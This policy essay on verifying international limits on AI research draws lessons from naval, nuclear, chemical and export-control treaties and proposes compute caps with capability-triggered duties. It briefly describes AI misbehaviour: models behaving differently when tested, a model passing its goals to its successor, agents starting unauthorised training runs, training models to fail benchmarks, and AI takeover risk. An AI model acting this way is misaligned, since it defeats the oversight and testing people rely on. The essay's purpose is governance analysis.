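Barnett adds that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he recommends cheap steps now. Governments could require new chips to report their location, steer small buyers towards renting chips in the cloud, and keep chip-making equipment in countries likely to accept inspections. These steps would help most with enforcing a compute limit, but they would also help with a use restriction, since inspectors can only read sessions on chips they know about.

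Waiting also has some advantages that deserve more weight in this argument. Carlsmith expects political support for restraint to grow as the effects of AI become obvious, and thinks AI itself could make some limits easier to carry out. He doubts that a limit could last for decades, though, because a new leader might withdraw and many countries could eventually build dangerous systems. Secure on-chip monitoring is also worth waiting for, but it may take two to five years to develop, and existing chips would then have to be replaced or retrofitted. An agreement that starts sooner would have to rely on inspectors inside data centres, at least at first.

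## What arms control shows about limits on quality, quantity and purpose

Governments have spent a century negotiating limits on weapons that their rivals could hide, and most of the treaties use three kinds of limit. A limit on quality restricts what a single weapon can do, for example by capping the calibre of its guns or the power of its explosion. A limit on quantity restricts how many weapons a country has, or how much they weigh in total. A limit on purpose leaves a material legal but forbids some uses of it, so a factory may make chlorine to treat water but not to fill shells.

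| Arms control | Closest AI limit | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Capability limit | A gun's calibre is fixed, but a model's research ability changes with its tools and with the effort examiners put into testing it |
| Quantity | Compute limit | Counting chips is simple, but a cap on research compute also depends on what the chips are for |
| Purpose | Use restriction | Few governments defend the use of poison gas, while AI research is the everyday business of the companies concerned |

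Some compute limits are closer to limits on quality than on quantity. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposed agreements and found that most would regulate a model once its training passes a set amount of compute, with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a threshold works like a maximum size for each warship, with no limit on the number of ships.

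### Battleships and cruisers

Five naval powers signed the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), usually called the Washington Naval Treaty. It limited the size and total tonnage of battleships and battle cruisers, known together as capital ships. For cruisers, the smaller and faster ships that protect or raid trade routes, it limited only the size and guns of each ship.

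| Type | Limit on each ship | Total for the US and for Britain | Total for Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 135,000 tons | 81,000 tons |
| Other warships, including cruisers | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | None | None |

If every capital ship were full-sized, the United States and Britain could have 15 each and Japan 9, far fewer than the admirals wanted. The US Navy's senior advisory board proposed 1,000,000 tons each for the American and British fleets and 600,000 for Japan's (Braisted 1991, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*).

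The rivalry moved to cruisers. *Naval Power*, a 1924 New Zealand newspaper article in the Papers Past archive, reported that Japan had begun eight cruisers since January 1922, while Britain and the United States had begun none. A September 1925 article in the same archive predicted a new arms race with cruisers in place of battleships. By 1927, according to Braisted, Britain was building 13 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Japan was building or planning eight, and the United States had started two of the eight Congress had authorised.

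Navies also treated the ceiling as a target. *Treaty Cruiser*, a reference article, describes the limits as setting both an upper and a lower bound on later designs, since no navy wanted a cruiser weaker than its rivals' best. Hansard's *Naval Construction* records that in June 1926 the minister in charge of the British navy told Parliament that Japan was building four cruisers of 7,100 tons and four of 10,000, and had started the smaller ones first. Companies would probably respond to a threshold on single training runs in a similar way, by planning many runs just below it.

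The treaty didn't cause all of this. Japan began one of the eight cruisers in the same month as the signing, so it must have planned that ship earlier. Cruisers were also a smaller problem than the battleships they replaced. By February 1929, the American cruiser programme came to just over 300,000 tons, whereas the treaty had allowed 475,000 fewer tons of battleships than the admirals had planned. Congress might never have paid for those battleships, so this comparison may overstate the treaty's effect. An AI limit that moves effort into something less dangerous could likewise be worth having even if the rivalry continues.

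The definition of a ton also caused trouble. The treaty measured a ship ready for sea but without fuel. But according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, completed ships kept the ratings their own navies had given them. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, the British revealed that their capital ships, which they had measured by a different national standard, actually came to about 604,000 tons. Braisted notes that the ratio between the British, American and Japanese battle fleets was therefore closer to 6:5:3 than to the 5:5:3 the Americans had intended. An AI agreement that relied on each company's own records of past compute would risk a similar discrepancy.

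The Geneva conference failed because Britain wanted 70 to 75 cruisers, about 600,000 tons, which was double the American proposal. Negotiators then looked for a "yardstick" to compare different ships. Admiral Hilary Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because the smaller gun fired faster, and a 20-year-old cruiser at 60% of a new one. The navy's advisory board preferred 50%. If these factors multiply, a 20-year-old 10,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns counts as 5,760 tons with Jones's age factor and 4,800 with the board's. Weighting chips by type raises the same difficulty, because each side will prefer weights that favour its own equipment.

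In 1930, the London Naval Treaty extended limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines and separated heavy cruisers from light ones (EBSCO, *London Naval Treaty*). It capped most submarines at 2,000 tons (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). But Japan walked out of the next round of talks on 15 January 1936 (U.S. Naval Institute), and naval limitation soon ended. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) concludes that the system was vulnerable because it was "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive".

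No inspectors checked compliance. Navies relied on notifications and attachés, and on the fact that shipyards were hard to hide. Foreign observers could count ships but couldn't weigh them, and several Japanese cruisers turned out heavier than Japan had declared. The Washington treaty limited capital ships, the most important warships of 1922, but it also let navies convert some that were due for scrapping into aircraft carriers. The American *Lexington* and the Japanese *Akagi*, which began as battle cruisers, became carriers this way and were among the most important warships of 1941.

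### Launchers and warheads

The nuclear powers had satellites to check compliance, so they set limits on things that satellites could see. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement as part of SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It stopped both from building new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The United States had 1,054 such launchers and the Soviet Union had 1,618. FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the text, also gives ceilings of 710 submarine launchers for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

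The United States and the Soviet Union each used its own satellites and other sensors to check compliance with SALT I, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The agreement allowed both countries to modernise their missiles and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, didn't limit warheads or bombers.

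Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. By the late 1970s, the United States had three on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, which made roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, the Pentagon's official history, concludes that SALT made the arms race worse because it allowed both modernisation and multiple warheads. This may blame the agreement too much. According to FAS's *SALT 1*, the United States was already fitting multiple warheads during the talks and had added no strategic missiles since 1967.

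A compute limit would leave a similar gap, because better methods get more capability from each FLOP. With this efficiency tripling each year, a sixfold gain like the one in warheads per launcher would take about 20 months.

Expecting a freeze can also encourage countries to build more weapons before it starts. Soviet land-based missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT I years. The freeze then preserved the Soviet lead in missile numbers, in return for the American lead in warheads and accuracy.

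The two sides never agreed on definitions for some terms. The agreement banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation wouldn't agree on what "heavy" meant. The Americans issued their own definition, which relied on the words "significantly greater". The two sides did agree that silo dimensions shouldn't increase by more than 10–15%. If width, length and depth each grew by 15%, volume would grow by 52%. SALT II, signed in 1979, settled how much silos could grow by limiting the increase in volume to 32%.

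SALT II also dealt with warheads, which had previously been left out. Its parties agreed to limit arms "quantitatively and qualitatively", according to The American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. A 1974 framework for the treaty had allowed each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Because satellites still couldn't see inside a missile, the final treaty counted every missile of a type as having multiple warheads if either side had ever tested that type with them. Drafters of AI limits could borrow this rule by treating every copy of a model as having the best research ability that anyone has demonstrated with that model.

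American officials had also considered slowing the development of new missiles by reducing the number of tests. The OSD Historical Office reports that they disagreed about whether to raise this with the Soviets. Reducing tests is the nearest Cold War equivalent of capping experiments. It would have slowed research without anyone having to judge the quality of the results, but missile tests are far easier to detect than experiments on 64 chips.

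Later treaties gave inspectors more access. Scher and colleagues cite START I, signed in 1991, under which each side shared nearly all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to read it. An AI treaty could require something similar for training logs, but companies would probably object more than the missile forces did, because a training log can contain the training method itself.

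### Measuring explosions and defining tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set the simplest kind of limit on quality. It banned underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union each measured the other's tests from a distance with seismometers. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The Soviets denied this, and American scientists disagreed about the readings.

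Much of the dispute was about the rock under the test sites. The hard, old rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmitted shock waves better than the rock under Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looked bigger. To use round numbers, if seismic magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in explosive power and the Soviet rock adds another 0.3, an analyst who uses the Nevada scale will overestimate the explosion by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 380 kilotons.

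In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site, with a cable buried near the bomb. A 1990 protocol gave both sides the right to measure larger tests this way, and the treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed. Tests under 150 kilotons had continued throughout, and weapons designers were moving towards smaller, more accurate warheads anyway, so the limit restricted them fairly little.

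The parties to an AI agreement could also calibrate their tests together, by running the same examinations on a few models that both sides know well. This would reduce disputes like the one over GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but not remove them, because a model may behave differently when it's being tested, whereas the rock at a nuclear test site doesn't. The nuclear negotiators also accepted that designers can't predict a bomb's power exactly, and agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year wouldn't count as violations. Developers can't predict a model's abilities exactly either, so a capability limit would need a similar allowance. However, a model slightly above the limit would still exist after the breach, unlike a test explosion, which is over in an instant.

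The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 went further and restricted development. Each side could defend two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptor launchers at each. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* says that the treaty banned testing and deploying mobile defences and those based at sea, in the air or in space. The treaty also banned developing them. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Senate that the ban on development applied only once a component left the laboratory for field testing, because neither side could verify what happened inside a laboratory.

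In 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme for missile defence that included lasers and particle beams. Two years later his administration argued that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's ban on development and testing covered only the kinds of technology known in 1972, so the United States could test newer kinds in space as long as it didn't deploy them. Leading senators and several of the treaty's negotiators rejected this reading. Congress restricted funding for such tests, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the older reading in 1993.

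A dispute over a radar was easier to settle than the one over whether the word "develop" covered lasers, which no photograph could resolve. American satellites spotted the large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, in a location that the treaty didn't allow. The Soviet government denied the violation for years before admitting it in 1989.

Training runs on monitored chips are AI's equivalent of field tests. A rule that applied only from that stage onward would be much easier to check than one covering every experiment, but it would miss much more than the ABM Treaty did. A faster training routine is useful as soon as a small experiment confirms it, while a missile defence has to leave the laboratory before it can shoot anything down. Drafters would also need to state whether the rule covers methods not yet invented.

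### Bans by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon mainly by what someone intends to do with it. Toxic chemicals count as weapons unless they are intended for purposes the convention allows, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and their "types and quantities" fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It covers chlorine, which waterworks use every day and which Syrian government forces used as a weapon after Syria joined the convention in 2013.

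Inspectors can't check people's intentions, so the convention also lists specific chemicals. The most dangerous group includes nerve agents such as sarin, and no country may hold more than one tonne of these in total, even for research. Countries declare factories that make or use listed chemicals, and inspectors visit them. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes.

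The general purpose criterion bans the use of a chemical as a weapon even if the lists don't yet include it. It already covered Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, though member states didn't add this family of chemicals to the lists until the next year.

A use restriction on AI could copy this structure, with a broad ban on unapproved AI research and a shorter list of activities that companies must declare, such as editing pretraining code or generating training data. The ban would then cover new research methods before anyone added them to the list. Quantity could also serve as evidence of purpose. A bank could run 50 coding agents without having to explain why, but it would need to explain running 10,000 on a cluster full of half-trained models. This would work better against large programmes than small ones, since 64 chips running overnight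 could serve almost any purpose.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspection body. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. An anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

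The Soviet Union's chemical and biological programmes both worked with materials that have civilian uses, so inspection seems to be a major reason why the chemical convention has done better than the biological one. It also helped that the chemical convention began after the Cold War and that armies had found gas less useful than they had hoped. The Soviet case also suggests that staff may not expose a large secret AI programme. Tens of thousands of people kept the biological programme mostly hidden for over a decade, although secrecy was easier in a closed society where they had little chance to talk to foreigners.

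### The Iran agreement

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers combined all three kinds of limit and added one on research.

| Kind of limit | What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Enriching uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Quantity | A stockpile of no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas | 15 years |
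| Quality | Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years |
| Research | Small-scale tests of a few advanced centrifuges, without accumulating enriched uranium | About 10 years |
| Purpose | No computer models that simulate nuclear explosives | No end date |

A limit on quality wasn't enough. A bomb typically uses uranium enriched to about 90%, but by the standard formula for enrichment work, enriching natural uranium to the permitted 3.67% takes roughly 70% of the effort of enriching it to 90%. A country with a huge stockpile at the permitted level would therefore be most of the way to a bomb. The agreed 300 kg of gas contains about 200 kg of uranium, enough for under 7 kg at 90%, or about a quarter of what inspectors treat as one bomb's worth.

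The limit on research protected the limit on the number of centrifuges, because an advanced centrifuge does several times as much work as an old one. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same problem with chips. A limit on the number of chips stays effective only if something also restrains improvements in chips and in the methods that run on them.

Inspectors monitored the enrichment plants continuously and could follow uranium from the mine and watch the manufacture of centrifuge parts. They were well equipped for this. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's figures of over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide. The ban on computer models, the part of the agreement most like a use restriction on AI, was harder to check. In 2017 the agency's head said that its tools for checking it were limited, and Russia disputed whether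 checking it was the agency's job at all.

The United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, reaching 60% enrichment in 2021. Under the agreement, Iran would have needed about a year to make enough material for a bomb. In 2023 a senior American defence official put the time at about 12 days. Iran could have shipped the uranium abroad and dismantled the new centrifuges, but it would have kept what its engineers had learned from building them. After an AI limit collapses, a company would similarly keep any methods it had discovered.

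### Checks on exported goods

Governments also limit purpose when they license exports. A machine tool can make car parts or missile parts, so the exporting government asks who will use it and for what. It may also carry out end-use checks, sending officials before the sale to confirm that the buyer is genuine, or afterwards to see whether the goods are at the licensed location. The United States does over a thousand of these checks a year with only about a dozen specialist officers posted abroad, helped by other embassy staff. The host government has to agree to the visits, and China has often delayed them.

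During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated such controls through a committee called CoCom. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Its licence application described them as a simpler model. CoCom learned of this only when an employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it. The seller had misstated the machines' quality and purpose, and no official had checked either.

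An end-use check can confirm that 1,000 chips are in the declared building on the day of the visit, but not what they computed the week before or who was renting them from another country. Diversion usually happens by resale through a third country, which serial numbers and repeated visits can help to detect. When customers use a model over the internet, there is no shipment to follow, so the supplier has to keep the records itself and the check is of session logs.

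### Where software breaks the analogy

Every successful limit above applied to physical objects that take time to build and have to be kept somewhere. A navy that secretly built an illegal battleship gained only one ship, but a company that trains an illegal model can run as many copies as its chips allow and give the weights to someone else in an afternoon. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, as Scher and colleagues describe, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray any vehicle leaving a former missile plant if it was large enough to carry a missile. Inspectors at a data centre would have a harder search, because model weights can be carried out on a portable drive.

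The best precedent for controlling software is discouraging. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a military item and restricted its export. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters also printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back in. But anyone could run PGP on a home computer, whereas the best AI models still need large clusters to train and expensive chips to run in bulk. As long as they do, governments can control the hardware even if they can't control copies of the model.

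Counting therefore works much better for chips than for models. The limits on cruisers and nuclear tests also didn't cap the total number, but each extra cruiser had to be built and each extra test used up a bomb, whereas an extra copy of a model costs almost nothing to make.

An inspector also cannot find and remove a model's research ability the way a warhead can be taken off a missile or highly enriched uranium can be diluted until it is useless for bombs. A coding model is more like chlorine, which can be used to clean water or as a weapon, and nobody can sell a version that only cleans water. The chemical weapons treaty therefore punishes the use of chlorine as a weapon, which leaves victims and residues as evidence. The evidence of automated AI research is a better model, perhaps months later, and the company can say that its staff had the idea.

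Governments and scientists have restricted research itself before. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private person discovered it. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. In 1994 governments set up a centre to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful work, so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. All three measures relied on relatively few people being able to do the work. An AI agreement could use similar measures while human judgement still limits the pace of research, but paying researchers wouldn't stop a rival from using a copied research agent.

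The pace of change may be the most serious difference between arms and AI. The Washington treaty kept the same limits on battleships for years, and 35,000 tons meant the same size of ship throughout. Scholefield and colleagues report that compute thresholds in proposed AI treaties are already expected to change, and they cite a recommendation to revise them as often as every couple of months. Arms negotiators have rarely worked that fast. They took seven years to follow the SALT I freeze on launchers with a treaty that restricted multiple warheads, and the US Senate never approved it. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 2,200 in seven years.

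## Combining compute limits with duties triggered by capability

Arms negotiators rarely revised their limits as fast as weapons changed. The drafters of an AI agreement could partly avoid this problem by deciding in advance what happens as models improve. A compute limit would apply from the first day. A measured improvement in AI's ability to do research, called a trigger, would start further duties without new negotiations.

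Compute limits and duties triggered by capability each make up for a weakness in the other. Inspectors can check a compute limit by counting chips and chip-hours, but the limit treats harmless and dangerous research alike. Capability tests can distinguish them to some extent, but their results are uncertain and easy to dispute. If a wrong test result makes the extra duties start too early or too late, the compute limit still applies. The compute limit also allows more time for testing. felipecalerof argues that capabilities should grow slowly enough for tests to catch dangerous ones as they emerge. Combining the two measures does little about hidden data centres.

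### The European Union's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act works in the reverse order, using compute as the trigger and then looking more closely at the model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can argue that its model is less risky than its compute suggests. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities or number of users.

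The threshold has worked fairly well as a first filter. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the run starts, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above the threshold, few enough to examine one by one. But the filter misses some capable models. DeepSeek-R1 took less than half the threshold amount of compute, but matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests when it came out. It's too early to know whether the duties reduce risk, because they took effect in August 2025 and the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them until a year later.

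The Act is also poorly suited to automated research. Toner and colleagues point out that it may not cover models that companies use only internally and outside the EU. If a company in California used an agent to speed up its training routines, and no European customer used that agent, the Act might impose no duties on the company.

### If-then pacing and risk ceilings

Under IFP's version of pacing, a company would have incentives to shift compute and staff out of risky research only after passing a capability threshold. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster than it does today. It mainly worries that jumps in capability like the one from Anthropic's Mythos model could start to happen weekly or daily.

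IFP doesn't set the thresholds, and it leaves open whether they should apply to the speed of research or to particular capabilities. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines first, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. This makes the proposal easy to accept now. But no limit applies below the thresholds, so the proposal works only if someone notices in time that a company has passed one.

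The AI Futures Project would start with the coarse limit. Its first step is a temporary pause, which the US government could impose with almost no preparation. Training would then resume under either minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research, or the nine-month rule. Meanwhile, the government would measure internal models with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally including some private benchmarks, and adjust the shares as results came in.

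The final step is a risk ceiling. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and set a maximum. A company could meet it by slowing down, by choosing a safer but less efficient training method, or by withdrawing a model it caught trying to pass its goals to its successor. The last two would not count toward meeting a compute limit.

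In the group's illustrative example, going at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The ceiling is meant to reduce that chance to about 40%. Split among three companies, the 40% comes to roughly 1% per company per month. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

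The 1% figure depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If each company's risk is constant and independent, the chance of avoiding a takeover for t months is 0.99^(3t), which falls to 60% after about 17 months, a total risk of 40%. If the ceiling stretched the period to three years, the total risk would reach 66%, and keeping it at 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.47% a month. A limit on total risk over the whole period would not reward companies for getting through it quickly.

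Nobody has shown that assessors can estimate these probabilities. METR's existing risk report doesn't give any, as the AI Futures Project notes, and companies would pressure anyone who did. felipecalerof would use this kind of judgement only to decide whether a company's safety case (its evidence that it can manage faster progress) earns a higher research cap. If regulators wrongly approve a case, the company gets somewhat more compute, but a cap still applies. This seems a better way to try out risk assessment than letting it replace the compute limit.

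### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed international plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four co-authors published in July 2026. It describes a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarises the plan's stages in Japanese.

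| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China pause development of new models, while existing ones keep running |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–35 | Countries gradually put AI to use, up to the level of top human experts |
| 2035–39 | The same ceiling applies while researchers learn to train and verify honest AI |
| From 2040 | Governments relax the rules if they have confirmed that AI is safe |

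The plan therefore combines a ceiling on capability with close monitoring of compute. In a forum post about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that each country would regulate its own companies and let the other countries check. They report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If 1% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted are outside those data centres, that is about 200,000 chips, which is enough for a serious secret programme.

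The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make compute visible to governments but contains no procedures for making decisions. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a different critic, says that American and Chinese regulators would coordinate bans on extremely dangerous research. All research would be public, so outsiders could see the evidence behind each ban. This would make a bad decision easier to criticise, but the two regulators could still disagree about the same evidence, so an agreement needs a default for that case.

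Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a stronger objection. Under the plan, software progress stops around 2030, but total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. An intelligence explosion could therefore start with about 100 times as much compute if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 10,000 times as much if it collapsed in 2040. The AI Futures Project accepts that international agreements build up this kind of overhang, and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a country that broke the deal would expect to lose its chips. This might deter a deliberate violation, but both governments would have to maintain a credible threat against each other's data centres for a decade. Slower growth in compute would reduce the danger more directly, but at a high economic cost.

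Reaching political agreement on the plan may be harder than designing it. A columnist in Semafor's *View* thinks the plan offers plenty of economic growth, but that it reads "a bit like a fairy tale" because it expects world leaders to set their own interests aside.

### Choosing an indicator

Any trigger must be based on something measurable. The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe produced three groups of indicators: tests of broad abilities, benchmarks for AI research, and signs from inside companies. Tests and benchmarks can give early warning, because models gain abilities before companies rely on those abilities. Signs from inside companies reflect real work but tend to come later, and companies may want to keep them secret.

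In this table, the first and third columns follow the workshop report. The other two are suggestions.

| Indicator | Who could measure it | Timing | How a company might steer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task a model can complete | Outside examiners | Early | Train the model to fail long tasks |
| Benchmarks for engineering and experiments | Outside examiners | Early | Train the model to fail them |
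| Compute needed to reach a fixed training loss | Auditors, from training records | Late | Leave the best methods out of the measured runs |
| Share of experiment compute that goes to AI-designed experiments | Auditors, from job records | Late | Have an engineer sign off on an agent's design |
| Gap between internal and public models | Auditors | Late | Release the model early to a few customers |
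| Researchers' impressions | Interviewers | Late | Coach the staff |

The workshop rated three of these as both valuable and easy to collect: task length, measurements of research progress (such as the compute needed to reach a fixed loss), and researchers' impressions. Impressions are too easily disputed to trigger a legal duty by themselves, but they could give auditors a reason to look more closely.

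Toner and colleagues also arrange research tasks as a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and warn that evidence of progress there may not appear until shortly before full automation. Drafters should therefore tie triggers to the lower rungs and track how quickly models move from one rung to the next.

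felipecalerof thinks no single trigger is best for detecting a runaway acceleration, and suggests combining several, such as staff productivity, the share of compute used by internal agents and growth in capability scores. A good pair would be one early indicator that examiners measure from outside and one late indicator that auditors take from company records. A company would then have to manipulate two different kinds of evidence.

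### A two-year example

Suppose an American agreement, with numbers invented for illustration, starts in January 2027. A company may use at most 20% of its compute for capability research. Every quarter, examiners chosen and paid by the government measure the 50% time horizon of the company's best internal model. Auditors separately measure the share of experimental compute used for experiments designed by AI. Results are due within 30 days, and any new duties start 14 days later.

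The first stage starts if the time horizon reaches 40 hours (a working week) or the AI-designed share reaches 25%. Its duties come from *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). Staff must understand the safety-critical details of how their models are trained and tested, detect agents that misuse compute (for example, by starting unauthorised training runs), and quickly tell the government about potentially catastrophic risks.

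The second stage starts only if the time horizon reaches 160 hours and the AI-designed share reaches 50%. The research cap then falls to 10%, and the nine-month rule applies. The company can regain the higher cap if its safety case is approved.

| Reading | Time horizon | AI-designed share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 20 hours | 10% | Compute limit only |
| April 2027 | 28 hours | 14% | No change |
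| July 2027 | 42 hours, disputed | 18% | First stage starts |
| October 2027 | 57 hours | 24% | No change |
| January 2028 | 80 hours | 32% | No change |
| April 2028 | Missing, 113 hours assumed | 41% | Company may not use its new model for research |
| July 2028 | Missing, 160 hours assumed | 52% | Second stage starts |
| October 2028 | 164 hours | 58% | Second stage applies again after a break |

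In July 2027 the company disputes the 42-hour estimate, claiming that the model was trained on similar tasks. A second team has 30 days to test the model on new tasks. The first-stage duties apply in the meantime, because they place little burden on the company, and they would end if the second estimate were below 40 hours. The second team's estimate is 41 hours. Both estimates have margins of error much larger than two hours, but the procedure still produces a decision by a fixed date.

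In March 2028 the company finishes a new model and keeps the examiners out, blaming a security upgrade. Under the agreement, nobody may use an untested model for research, and a value projected from the trend replaces any missing reading. The time horizon has been doubling about every six months, so the projected value reaches 160 hours in July and the second stage starts automatically. The company then lets the examiners in. They measure 130 hours in August, which ends the second stage until the October reading starts it again. By delaying the test, the company entered the second stage in July instead of October. Similarly, felipecalerof suggests automatic circuit-breakers because a central body might decide too slowly.

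### False alarms, steering and delay

Triggers have the same weaknesses as the tests they rely on, but the drafters can choose whether false alarms or missed crossings happen more often. Suppose each indicator has a 5% chance every quarter of wrongly showing that a company has passed a threshold, and a 40% chance of missing it when the company has, and that the errors are independent.

| Duties start if | False alarm in a quarter | At least one false alarm in two years | Chance of missing a real crossing at one reading |
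|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two indicators passes | 9.8% | 56% | 16% |
| Both of two indicators pass | 0.25% | 2% | 64% |
| Any two of three indicators pass | 0.7% | 6% | 35% |

The first rule suits light duties such as reporting. The second protects companies from having a heavy duty imposed by mistake, but it misses nearly two thirds of real crossings. In the example, a third indicator would greatly improve the second stage. In practice the indicators' errors wouldn't be fully independent, because a company that wanted to avoid a duty would try to influence every indicator at once.

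Companies can also influence an indicator without lying. To stay below 50%, the company in the example might have its engineers design more experiments themselves. The agreement would then be working, because people would be doing more of the research, unless the engineers were just putting their names on the agents' designs. Auditors should be suspicious if the share stays at 49% for several quarters while the time horizon keeps doubling, and could ask the engineers to explain a few of the experiments without AI help.

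Delay is a more serious problem. A model that passes a threshold the day after a reading goes unmeasured for almost three months, and the deadlines for results and duties add another month and a half. If the delay is d months and the time horizon doubles every T months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) before the duty applies.

| Doubling time | Growth in 4.5 months | Threshold needed for duties to start by 160 hours |
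|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 95 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 73 hours |
| 1 month | 23 times | 7 hours |

METR's standard scoring already put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon above 7 hours in June 2026. A quarterly trigger would therefore be useless in the kind of rapid acceleration it is meant to catch. More frequent readings help a lot. If auditors read the job records every week and duties started a week later, the time horizon would grow only about 1.4-fold before the duties applied, even if it doubled every month.

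The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good once AI can fully automate coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. But it worries that by the time everyone agrees this has happened, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Its members disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, though they all support piloting a moderate version immediately.

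This is the best reason to have a compute limit in force before any trigger is reached. The limit has to be tight enough to keep the doubling time much longer than the time it takes to measure and respond. IFP's design would need either very fast measurements or very low thresholds to provide the same protection.

### Relaxing the limits

A measurement of model capability can trigger a duty but is a poor way to decide when to end it, because the best model's ability rarely falls. To end the duty, the parties need separate evidence that the risk has gone down. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None specifies when its purpose would be achieved and the treaty should end. Most have time limits or withdrawal clauses instead.

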